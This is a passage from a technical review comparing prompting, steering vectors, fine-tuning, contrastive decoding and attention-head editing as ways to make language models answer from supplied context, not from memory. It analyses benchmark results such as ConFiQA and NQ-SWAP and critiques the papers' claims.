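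For the word range, the gap shrank to about 9 points. A range allows small miscounts, so a wording that makes a model miss by a word or two does not always cause a failure. A model's sensitivity to wording also depends on the requirement. Claude Haiku's results hardly changed with the wording of the keyword requirement, but it had the largest gap on the word range.

The rest of the evidence does not support a simple rule such as "avoid negative instructions". When Zhan and colleagues asked nine models for an exact number of words, 54.9% of responses complied with "Answer using exactly N words". Compliance fell to 48.2% with a longer positive sentence and to 36.7% with a positive sentence that put the number at the end, close to the 33.8% for an "avoid" wording. In another test, which required a response in JSON, a structured data format, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% compliance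 against 13.1% for the positive wording. GPT-4o mini accounts for that result, because its compliance rose from 7% to 55%. Four of the other five models hardly ever complied with any wording.

Five people checked whether six of the exact-count wordings meant the same thing. All five read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as requiring exactly N words, yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower with this wording than with the plain instruction. Ambiguity to human readers therefore does not explain the drop. The annotators did not judge the keyword wordings, which produced the largest gap, so ambiguity could still explain that gap.

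Rewording can also change which model appears best. When the prompt was worded "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth among eleven models. If a comparison of prompting with steering tests only one prompt, its result could likewise depend on the wording.

These requirements concern the form of a response, not its source, so they are indirect evidence about context faithfulness. Instructions to use the context have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues compared weak ("Try to answer based on…"), neutral ("Answer the question based only on…") and strong ("You MUST strictly and exclusively use…") instructions on two small models, averaging over tasks that called for the passage, memory or both. Mistral 7B scored 45.7%, 46.5% and 49.5% respectively, while OLMo2 7B scored 45.2%, 44.5% and 30.8%. Even Mistral did worst with the strong instruction on the task where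 it should have helped most, which was answering from a plausible passage that contradicted the model's belief. Accuracy on that task was 57.8% with the weak instruction and 53.9% with the strong one.

The larger models that Canedo tested were less sensitive to wording. Without the facts, two wordings of the strict prompt produced F1 scores of 0.035 and 0.019. Supplying the facts raised the score by about 0.56 with one wording and 0.58 with the other. Two wordings are too few to generalize from, and a later section covers a comparison of ten.

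### Why equivalent prompts can diverge

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a mathematical account based on a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates how much a function changes by multiplying its slope at a point by the distance moved from that point. If a hill rises 0.1 metres for every metre walked, walking 20 metres should gain about 2 metres of height. The estimate is good for short distances and gets worse if the slope changes along the way.

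In a language model, the position is the vector that represents the prompt at some layer, and the height is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and let g be the gradient at h₀, the list of slopes in every direction. Then:

change in log-probability ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. This sum cannot exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, so there is an upper limit:

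size of the change ≤ length of g × length of (h₁ − h₀)

Suppose g is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and rewording the prompt moves the vector by (3, 4), which has length 5. The limit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The estimated change is 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4, also 2.5, which makes the token about 12 times as probable. If rewording moves the vector by (4, −3) instead, the distance and the limit stay the same, but the estimated change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3, or zero. Two prompts can therefore have vectors that are far apart without producing different answers, if the vectors differ in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

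Liu and Chu measured these quantities in eleven small models of at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. They interpret this to mean that language models do not bring equivalent prompts together, so nothing forces the answers to agree.

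The contrast is weaker than it appears. The image classifier's vectors were all rescaled to the same length before distances were measured, but a distance of 70 is impossible between vectors rescaled this way. Each layer of a language model adds to the residual stream, so its vectors can grow longer, and this alone can increase the distances between them. A linear estimate is also least reliable over long distances. Finally, a high upper limit on the change in the answer allows a large change but doesn't show that one happens.

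Liu and Chu obtained more direct evidence by intervening on the model. They ran it on one prompt, replaced the vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49. It fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three-quarters. In terms of probability, the gap fell from a factor of about 12 to a factor of about 2. This shows that changing activations can undo part of the effect of a change in wording, although some reduction is unsurprising because a late replacement leaves few layers in which the results can diverge again. Unlike a steering vector, this method needs a separate run on the second prompt to obtain the replacement.

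Of the kinds of rewording compared, typing errors usually moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation. Replacing words with synonyms moved them least, probably because it leaves most of the tokens unchanged.

### Rewording the passage instead of the instruction

In the knowledge-graph experiments, changing how the prompt presented its facts had much smaller effects. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats, including ordinary prose, tables and database notation. The five formats that named the relations in words scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The two that used only code numbers scored about 0.50, and most of that loss came from the simplest questions. Scattering the relevant triples through the list instead of grouping them changed F1 by 0.006. In a test on four of the models, replacing every triple not needed for the answer with one about an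 unrelated subject changed F1 by 0.003.

Removing the answer had a far larger effect. When Canedo replaced the triples with those from a different question, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 under the strict prompt and from 0.627 to 0.231 under the permissive one. The remaining score under the permissive prompt came from memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer without facts and 0.006 on those they could not.

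Changing the claim itself also affects whether a model uses it, and the size of the effect depends on how believable the new claim is. In one example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine when it had no document. The figure in the original document was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted that figure and a false 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the figure was changed to 300 mg.

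Passages may tolerate rewording better than instructions partly because a passage contains the words of the answer. Attention heads can copy those words whether they appear in a sentence or a table. An instruction such as "use this word exactly once" contains no answer to copy, so the model has to infer what the instruction requires and follow it throughout the response.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the tests were scored. Zhan and colleagues counted a response as a failure if it missed the target by even one word, whereas F1 gives partial credit. Their result for the word range suggests that a more lenient measure makes the effect of wording look smaller.

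The knowledge-graph facts were also true, so they usually didn't conflict with the models' memory. When context and memory do conflict, presentation can matter more, as the 15-point gain from adding explanations to passages shows. Words such as "definitely" or "unverified rumor" inside a passage can also shift a model's choice. But Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which assertive phrasing increased reliance on the context in controlled tests but had almost no correlation with reliance in real documents. An operator whose retrieved pages already contain the answer may therefore gain little from rewriting them and more from testing several wordings of the instruction.

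## A steering vector against an opinion-and-instruction prompt

Anand and colleagues directly compared how far a prompt and a change to the activations can move a model's answers, which experiments on wording alone cannot do. They tested the opinion-and-instruction prompt that Zhou and colleagues introduced, a steering vector, and both together on three models. They call their steering method ContextFocus.

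In one example, they told Llama 3.1 8B that Brian Niccol is the chief executive of Starbucks and asked who holds the post. The model replied that Kevin Johnson did, and that Niccol ran the restaurant chain Chipotle. Niccol had moved to Starbucks in 2024, after the model's training data ended. With the steering vector added, the model answered "Brian Niccol".

### Building the vector

The vector comes from 1,501 questions in NQ-SWAP, the Natural Questions passages altered by entity substitution. For each question, Anand and colleagues wrote two prompts. The positive prompt contains an instruction to answer from the context, the altered passage and the question. The negative prompt contains only the question. One of the passages gives the figure skater Mirai Nagasu as the actor who played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*, and the question asks who played him. (It was Rob Reiner.)

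As in the recipe by Panickssery and colleagues, the vector for each layer is the average difference in activations, here taken at the last token:

activation(instruction, passage, question) − activation(question)

The model doesn't write an answer at this stage, so calculating the vector doesn't require knowing which answers were faithful. Anand and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the instruction and drew one at random for each question, to keep the vector from depending on one wording.

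To choose a layer, they added twice the vector at each layer in turn on 200 other NQ-SWAP questions and kept the layer that gave the highest context-answer rate. This was layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11 of 32 in Mistral 7B and layer 32 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the main tests, they added twice the vector at the chosen layer to every token after the prompt.

The vector is therefore made from prompts. It is the average shift that a passage and an instruction to use it cause in the model's activations. The test prompts also contain a passage and an instruction, so they have probably already moved the model in this direction, and steering moves it further. ContextFocus thus strengthens the effect of a prompt more than it replaces the prompt.

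### What the passage and the instruction each contribute

The positive and negative prompts differ in the passage and the instruction. Anand and colleagues built a vector for each difference and tested both, along with the original vector, on Llama 3.1 8B with NQ-SWAP questions. All figures are percentages.

| Vector | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | p_s | p_o | M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
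| None | – | – | 55.5 | 22.8 | 29.1 |
| Context only | passage, question | question | 67.0 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| Instruction only | instruction, passage, question | passage, question | 64.0 | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| Both (ContextFocus) | instruction, passage, question | question | 75.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that it is critical to contrast the passage and the instruction jointly. However, the combined vector is just the sum of the other two. If h stands for the activation, s for the instruction, c for the passage and q for the question, then:

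h(s, c, q) − h(q) = [h(c, q) − h(q)] + [h(s, c, q) − h(c, q)]

The gains in context answers also add up. The context vector raised p_s by 11.5 points, the instruction vector by 8.5 and the combined vector by 19.9, as expected if each part contributed independently. The result therefore doesn't show that either part needs the other. The combined vector is probably also longer than its parts, so applying it at a strength of 2 would change the model's activations more. Scaling all three vectors to the same length would show how much of the combined vector's advantage comes from its direction.

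Anand and colleagues also built a vector from multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues had done for other behaviours. Each question offered the passage's answer and the true answer, and the two prompts differed only in the answer letter at the end. This vector reached a p_s of 69.5%, slightly above the context-only vector and about six points below ContextFocus.

### ConFiQA

The main comparison uses ConFiQA, the benchmark that Bi and colleagues built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose subjects from the most visited Wikipedia pages, so that models would probably remember the facts. They then had GPT-4 write a description of about 100 words around each true fact, and replaced the fact with a false one of the same type. The benchmark has three parts of 6,000 questions each:

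- **QA (question answering)** needs one fact, which is false in the passage. One passage places Kyiv in South America, and the question asks which continent the city is in.
- **MR (multi-hop reasoning)** needs two to four facts, one of them false. One passage makes the Indian film *Gully Boy* American, and the question asks for the currency of its country of origin. The context's answer is the US dollar.
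- **MC (multi-conflicts)** also needs two to four facts, all of them false. One passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and gives Željko Komšić as the US president. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country, and the context's answer is Komšić.

The altered passages still contain many clues to the truth. The one about *Gully Boy* describes a Hindi-language film about a rapper from the slums of Mumbai. It also contains the words "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the replacement program mistook "in" for India's country code. It is sometimes reasonable for a model to reject such a passage.

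When a question combines several facts, an answer can also follow one false statement in the context and contradict another. In one case from Anand and colleagues, the passage gives France as Batman's country of origin and Irish as the official language of France. The question asks for the official language of Batman's country of origin. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered that the official language of France is French, not Irish. The context's answer is Irish and the true answer is English, so this response probably counts towards neither rate.

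### The prompt and the vector side by side

The base prompt in these tests tells the model to answer according to the given context, in one sentence. The opinion-and-instruction prompt keeps that instruction and attributes the context to Bob, as in the template by Zhou and colleagues. The table gives the context-answer rate, p_s, in per cent.

| Model | Part | Base | Prompt alone | Steering alone | Both |
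|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QA | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MR | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MC | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| Mistral 7B | QA | 58.9 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MR | 29.3 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 51.4 |
| Mistral 7B | MC | 19.7 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | QA | 47.3 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MR | 37.1 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
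| Llama 3.1 70B | MC | 28.8 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 53.4 |

On the single-fact questions, the prompt and the vector did about equally well, with the vector ahead by less than two points on all three models. Anand and colleagues drew 1,500 random questions from each part in each run. With separate samples of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3.5 points between two equally good methods.

On the multi-hop tests, steering had a large advantage on only one of the three models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vector scored 18 points higher than the prompt on MR and 23 higher on MC. On Mistral, the prompt scored higher by less than two points on each, which could again be chance. On the 70B model, the prompt scored 5 points higher on MR and 10 higher on MC. Larger models may benefit more from a prompt, but the comparison includes only one large model. Anand and colleagues also report a comparison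 of steering strengths only for the 8B model, and a different strength might have closed the gap on the 70B model.

Anand and colleagues write that ContextFocus achieves a higher p_s than prompting alone on every dataset. This is true of the vector and prompt together, which beat the prompt alone in all nine rows, but the vector by itself scored lower than the prompt in four.

Their claim that steering "composes naturally" with prompting also needs a qualification. In seven rows, adding the prompt to the vector raised p_s by 7 to 15 points. But on Llama 3.1 8B it lowered p_s by 5.5 points on MR and 4.7 on MC, drops that are hard to attribute to chance. An operator who steers this model and expects multi-hop questions should probably omit the prompt. On the 70B model, an operator who already uses the prompt would gain only two or three points on such questions by adding the vector.

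### Where the other measures disagree

The memory-answer rate and the reluctance ratio sometimes rank the methods differently.

| Model | Part | p_o, prompt alone | p_o, steering alone | M_R, prompt alone | M_R, steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QA | 15.4 | 9.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MR | 24.4 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MC | 18.5 | 10.2 | 38.2 | 16.1 |
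| Mistral 7B | QA | 15.5 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MR | 23.7 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | MC | 16.7 | 19.3 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | QA | 21.1 | 14.4 | 24.8 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MR | 24.5 | 22.9 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MC | 20.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 28.8 |

On single-fact questions, both Llama models answered from memory less often with the vector than with the prompt, but gave the context's answer at nearly the same rate. With the vector, more of their responses matched neither answer. On the 8B model, these made up at least 20% of responses with steering and at least 14% with the prompt. This shift is an improvement if the model abstained instead of answering from memory, but not if it named a third entity. Anand and colleagues don't report what these responses contained.

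Comparing only M_R would miss large differences between the prompt and steering for the 70B model on MC. The prompt produced almost ten points more context answers than steering, but M_R was practically the same because the prompt also left more memory answers. At least 43% of the steered responses matched neither answer, compared with at least 29% under the prompt.

When the prompt reduced the benefit of steering on Llama 3.1 8B, the lost context answers likewise did not turn into memory answers. The memory-answer rate fell from 16.1% to 14.9% on MR and stayed at about 10% on MC. Some of the lost answers may have become mixed answers like the one about Batman.

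### How strongly to steer

Anand and colleagues varied the steering strength on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a response as looping if it scored above 5% on a measure of short phrases repeated back to back.

| Strength | p_s | p_o | M_R | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
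| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 17.1 | 52.9 |

They attribute these figures to NQ-SWAP in one place and to 1,000 single-fact ConFiQA questions in another. ConFiQA is more likely the source, because the unsteered rate of 36.1% is close to the 35.3% in their main ConFiQA results and far from the 55.5% they report for NQ-SWAP.

Most of the gain came from raising the steering strength from 0 to 1, so the method doesn't depend on finding the exact strength. At a strength of 4, however, the model gave the context's answer less often than it did without steering, and more than half of its responses looped.

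Looping explains little of the loss at a strength of 3, where p_s fell by 13.5 points but only 4.2% of responses looped. Truncation may explain more of it. At that strength, the model's answer to the Starbucks question was "Brian Nic", which a search for the full name would miss.

M_R was lowest at a steering strength of 3, when context answers had already dropped sharply. At a strength of 4 it was still 17.1%, slightly better than the 17.9% that the prompt alone achieved on single-fact questions. But the prompt produced context answers to 70.4% of those questions, almost three times the rate with steering at a strength of 4.

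*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one way strong steering can harm a model. A steering vector can move attention away from earlier tokens that the task depends on, and this effect grew with steering strength. If ContextFocus has the same effect, a vector intended to make the model use the passage could, at high strengths, interfere with retrieving words from it. This is a guess, because Anand and colleagues did not measure attention.

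They found that the best steering strength varies between inputs. Stronger steering helped on some questions but damaged the text on a few others. They suggest adjusting the strength to each input, as some later methods do with a gate.

### Fine-tuning and contrastive decoding

Anand and colleagues also compared ContextFocus with ContextDPO, the fine-tuning method from Bi and colleagues, and with a form of contrastive decoding called COIECD.

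ContextDPO trains on pairs of answers that spell out each step of the reasoning. For *Gully Boy*, the faithful answer states that the film originated in the United States and that the US currency is the dollar, while the stubborn one states that it originated in India and that India's currency is the rupee. Training makes the faithful answer more probable relative to the stubborn one than it was in the original model.

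Contrastive decoding leaves the weights alone. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which each candidate for the next token receives a weight:

weight = p(with context) × [p(with context) / p(without context)]^α

Suppose α is 1 and the model gives "Musk" a probability of 0.4 with the passage and 0.1 without it, while "Dorsey" has 0.6 with the passage and 0.9 without it. The weight for "Musk" is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the weight for "Dorsey" is 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4. After rescaling, "Musk" has a probability of 0.8, so it is now more likely than "Dorsey".

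*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents COIECD, a decoding method that adds a test for conflict. It compares how surprising a token is given the context with how uncertain the model was without the context. If the two differ by more than a set bound, the method treats the token as conflicting and adjusts its probability differently from those of other tokens. It aims to help when there is a conflict without doing harm when there is none.

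In this table, the first figure in each cell is p_s with the base prompt and the second is p_s with the opinion-and-instruction prompt.

| Model | Method | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | COIECD | 35.5 / 69.7 | 34.1 / 41.9 | 14.8 / 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ContextDPO | 58.4 / 81.1 | 57.5 / 59.8 | 46.3 / 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ContextFocus | 70.9 / 77.5 | 54.5 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 48.6 |
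| Mistral 7B | COIECD | 62.1 / 71.0 | 32.9 / 45.0 | 25.9 / 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B | ContextDPO | 72.9 / 77.4 | 42.2 / 57.3 | 32.9 / 56.9 |
| Mistral 7B | ContextFocus | 67.8 / 75.1 | 40.5 / 51.4 | 35.1 / 50.6 |

Fine-tuning combined with the prompt gave the highest p_s in every column for both models. Without the prompt, fine-tuning and steering each led on three of the six comparisons. ContextDPO had the advantage of training on 13,500 ConFiQA examples, whereas the steering vector came from a different dataset. Anand and colleagues needed about 13 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to build the vector and more than five and a half hours to fine-tune the model.

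COIECD gained at most about six points over the base prompt and was slow, because it runs the model three times for each token. Llama took an average of 5.0 seconds per response with COIECD, 1.9 seconds without any method and 1.25 seconds with steering. For Mistral, the times were 4.3, 1.2 and 1.2 seconds.

Steering halved the average length of Llama's responses, from 31.2 tokens to 15.6, but didn't make it generate tokens faster. The shorter length could also have affected the scores, because the scoring rule penalizes corrections and a shorter response has less room for one. When asked who composed the music for *Titanic*, the unsteered model named James Horner and added that it was not John Williams, whom the passage had credited. The steered model only repeated the passage's claim. However, Mistral's p_s rose by 9 to 15 points even though its responses became only about two tokens shorter,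 so brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Whether the prompt had a fair chance

The base prompt already told the model to answer from the context, so comparing it with the opinion-and-instruction prompt measures only what Bob adds to an instruction. The gain from prompting as a whole could be larger. Steering also had to improve on a prompt that already included this instruction, which makes its gains more impressive.

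The vector also received more tuning than the prompt. Anand and colleagues tried every layer and several strengths for the vector, but only one version of the opinion-and-instruction prompt. If the strength comparison used ConFiQA, part of the vector's tuning took place on the test benchmark. They had already written 20 phrasings of the instruction to build the vector, and could have tried each one on the 200 questions they used to choose the layer. They also gave the model no worked examples, which mattered more than the template in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

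Results with a different version of the prompt suggest that its wording matters. Bi and colleagues also tested what they call an opinion-and-instruction prompt on ConFiQA, but the template they print contains only Bob's statement and the question about his opinion, with no separate instruction. On Llama 3 8B, this prompt lowered p_s by about three points on QA. It also lowered p_s from 30.6% to 24.0% on MR and from 21.7% to 13.0% on MC. Anand and colleagues' version, which includes an instruction, doubled p_s on QA for Llama 3.1 8B and raised it on the other two parts. The models are different releases, so the missing instruction may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a comparison that used the template without an instruction could have made prompting look useless.

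The result for steering depends just as much on the choice of vector. Anand and colleagues also built vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from ConFiQA's own training questions. Even on ConFiQA, these did worse than the vector from NQ-SWAP, with p_s of about 55% on QA, 44% on MR and 26% on MC, compared with 71%, 54% and 53%. The prompt alone beat the ConFiQA vectors on QA and MC. More data made no difference, since a vector from 1,500 examples pointed in almost exactly the same direction as one from 13,500. Anand and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they may have kept the layer and strength that suited the NQ-SWAP vector. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ContextFocus as a baseline and also found a smaller gain, with Llama 3.1 8B's context answers on NQ-SWAP rising from 49.4% to 56.8%.

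### Passages that do not answer the question

Every ConFiQA passage contains an answer for the model to adopt, so the benchmark doesn't test what steering does when the passage is irrelevant. Anand and colleagues give one example, in which they supplied a description of the first Harry Potter book and asked about the prophecy in the fifth. Without steering, the model explained the prophecy at length from memory. At a steering strength of 1, it answered that the text did not mention the prophecy, which is the faithful response. At a strength of 3, it began to describe a prophecy and then repeated the word "mother's" over and over.

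Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, systematically tested irrelevant passages, using other steering vectors built from NQ-SWAP. Like ContextFocus, one of their methods averages the differences in activations between two prompts, but both of its prompts contain the passage. One ends with the passage's answer and the other with the original answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised how often the model gave exactly the expected answer from 35% to 52% when the passage stated a new answer. Without a passage, the rate hardly changed, from 49% to 48%.

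They then added distractors, passages on the same topic that did not answer the question. For example, when the question asked who won the 1994 college basketball championship, the distractor named the 1996 winner. Accuracy fell from 46% without steering to 25% with it. All five steering methods they tried lowered accuracy on distractors by 10 to 25 points in all four models.

Some of this loss may be harmless. Goyal and Daumé counted only the original answer as correct, so a model would fail their test if it replied that the passage did not name the 1994 winner, although that reply is faithful to the context. They did not test whether a prompt telling the model to rely on the passage would cause a similar loss.

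## Editing attention heads, neurons and sparse features

ContextFocus adds the same vector to the residual stream for every question, which can also disturb information unrelated to the choice between context and memory. Other methods change only the components that seem to control this choice. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for those components among the attention heads.

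### Switching heads off

Jin and colleagues asked eight models for the capitals of countries and kept the questions that each model answered correctly from memory. They then put a false sentence before each question, such as "The capital of France is Rome." GPT-2 XL, one of the models, has 1,200 attention heads. In its middle and late layers, some heads mainly supplied the remembered answer (Paris), while others mainly supplied the one in the false sentence (Rome). Jin and colleagues call these memory heads and context heads.

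Their method, PH3, measures each head's influence separately. To find out how much a head supports the context's answer, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder, run the model again and record the new outputs.
3. Run the model on the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

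The head's score is the amount by which this replacement reduces the context answer's lead:

score = [p(Rome) − p(Paris)] in step 1 − [p(Rome) − p(Paris)] in step 3

Suppose Rome has a probability of 0.6 and Paris 0.3 in step 1, and the replacement changes these to 0.4 and 0.5. The score is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, so the head supports the context. A negative score means the head works against it. To make the model follow its context, PH3 sets the outputs of the lowest-scoring heads to zero. Switching off 5% of the heads usually worked well. To make the model follow its memory, PH3 calculates a similar score for the remembered answer, using a prompt with the country's name removed.

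On capitals, PH3 raised the average rate at which the eight models answered from context from 50.3% to 88.8%. When used to favor memory instead, it raised the average rate of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%.

Jin and colleagues also tested a prompt: "Please answer the question based on the given context, ignoring your internal memory." They conclude that PH3 significantly outperforms the other methods, but averaging their results over the eight models gives a closer contest. These are the context-answer rates in per cent:

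| Questions | No method | Prompt | PH3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one false sentence | 50 | 85 | 89 | 98 |
| Capitals, longer document | 40 | 54 | 69 | 81 |
| Official languages | 73 | 85 | 87 | 94 |
| Countries of cities | 62 | 82 | 88 | 96 |
| Continents of countries | 72 | 86 | 79 | 93 |

PH3 beat the prompt by a large margin only on the longer documents, and the prompt did better on continents. Combining PH3 with the prompt gave the highest average on every set of questions. The heads in PH3 were chosen using only questions about capitals paired with one false sentence, so the other rows also show that the same heads work for other facts and formats.

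When Jin and colleagues instead told the models to use their memory and ignore the context, the average share of capital-city questions they answered from memory fell from 50% to 21%. Most of these models had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so this result is weak evidence about current chat models.

On Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, the prompt alone raised the average recall of three models by 2.4 points, PH3 alone raised it by 4.8, and the two together raised it by 6.2. Jin and colleagues credit PH3 with the full 6.2-point gain. A later section covers PH3's performance on more realistic data.

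PH3 needs a separate patched run for every head and about 200 questions to choose how many heads to remove. After the heads are removed, it adds no computation at run time. However, Jin and colleagues warn that these heads may have other functions, and they did not measure how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

### Whether heads specialize in one source

PH3 assumes that a head that supports memory in one prompt will also support it in others. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this assumption in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* with a short and a long version of the passage. The short version was a single false sentence, as in PH3, and the long version was a paragraph that elaborated on the false claim, for example by describing Beijing as the heart of France.

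They ranked the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, by how much switching off each one raised the probability of the context's answer in the short version. The table shows the change in that probability for the top four heads.

| Head (layer, number) | One false sentence | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

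Switching off either of the last two heads helped the context's answer when the passage was one sentence and hurt it when the passage was a paragraph. An operator who removed them to make the model more faithful could therefore make it less faithful on longer passages. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition a head whose removal helps the context is a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

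Li and colleagues conclude that a head can carry both kinds of information, and that its output depends on its input from earlier layers. They support this with a mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer model that learns to recall a fact about a subject and to repeat the word that followed an earlier trigger word. Ordinary training on both tasks can produce a single head that performs both. If a prompt contains both a known subject and a repeated trigger word, the two tasks have different answers, and the model gives the answer to whichever task training has made stronger.

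Jin and colleagues' results on longer documents partly fit this account. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads chosen using single sentences raised the share of answers that followed the context from 40% to 76% on single sentences, but lowered it from 35% to 33% on documents. The other seven models, however, improved on documents too, five of them by more than 25 points, so many of the heads must have kept their roles.

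*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) also found that switching off selected context heads made context-following collapse in every model version tested, while switching off the same number of random late-layer heads had almost no effect. The most important heads were mostly the same after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On longer passages, the top ten heads were the same before and after tuning in a Qwen model, and eight of the ten were the same in Llama and Gemma models.

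That comparison was between versions of a model given the same kind of passage, so it doesn't test whether a head favours a different source when the passage changes. Li and colleagues' table does, but only for four heads in one model on questions about capitals. Together, the experiments suggest that some heads consistently matter to the choice between sources, but which source a head favours can depend on the passage.

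### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice") to handle heads that favor the context in some prompts and the model's memory in others. It scores each head on only four examples, each in three versions, with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph. It tries strengthening and weakening the head, and rejects any change that makes the desired answer less likely in any version. It then keeps the best five heads in small models, or ten in larger ones.

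Choosing consistent heads doesn't fully solve the problem, because changes to several heads can interfere with one another. In a test on long passages, Li and colleagues removed heads that each raised the probability of the remembered answer when removed alone. Removing the best head raised the probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Removing a head changes what later heads receive, so a later head may already support the remembered answer by the time the method removes it.

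JuICE therefore runs the model once without changes and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In a second run, it adds a multiple of each saved output to what the head now produces:

new output = current output + β × saved output

A positive β strengthens the head's original contribution and a negative β counteracts it. Suppose a head contributes 4 units towards the context's answer in the first run, but after changes to earlier layers it contributes 1 unit towards memory (−1). Switching the head off would give 0, losing that unit. With a β of −1, JuICE subtracts the original 4 from −1, giving −5, a strong push towards memory.

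When long passages stated false facts, Llama 3 8B gave the true answer in an average of 0.4% of cases on its own, 3.7% with a prompt and 39.2% with PH3. JuICE, which runs the model twice, raised this to 84.7%. A version that chose heads the same way but ran the model only once reached 73.7%.

These tests may have put prompting at a disadvantage. All six models were base models, which have had no instruction tuning. For the single-sentence conflicts, the prompt began "Ignore the preceding statement", but Li and colleagues report placing their instructions before the task, so the statement came after the prompt.

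JuICE's advantage was less clear when the aim was to follow the context. For questions with a passage, the prompt was nearly identical to Jin and colleagues' prompt. The table shows the percentage of NQ-Swap questions on which each model gave the context's answer.

| Model | No method | Prompt | Contrastive decoding | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 38.7 | 40.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
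| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 39.6 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 17.1 | 11.2 | 41.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 24.8 | 22.7 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 10.4 | 11.3 | 37.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

JuICE scored highest on three models, by less than two points each time. On the other three, contrastive decoding beat it by 11 to 24 points. On Llama 3, JuICE scored only two points higher than the prompt.

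JuICE beat every other method on average across the five tasks that Li and colleagues combined, but four of those tasks mostly test whether a model can depart from a familiar phrase. One asks for a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". On these proverb endings, JuICE raised Llama 3's score from 24.5% to 75.4%, while the prompt left it at 23.9%. JuICE also used this task to select its attention heads, so its average probably overstates how much it helps a model answer from a document.

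JuICE needs very little data to choose its heads, and on Gemma one example was enough. However, it needs a validation set to choose β and processes each prompt twice. Li and colleagues say it may not suit applications where efficiency is critical.

### Adding and removing sparse features

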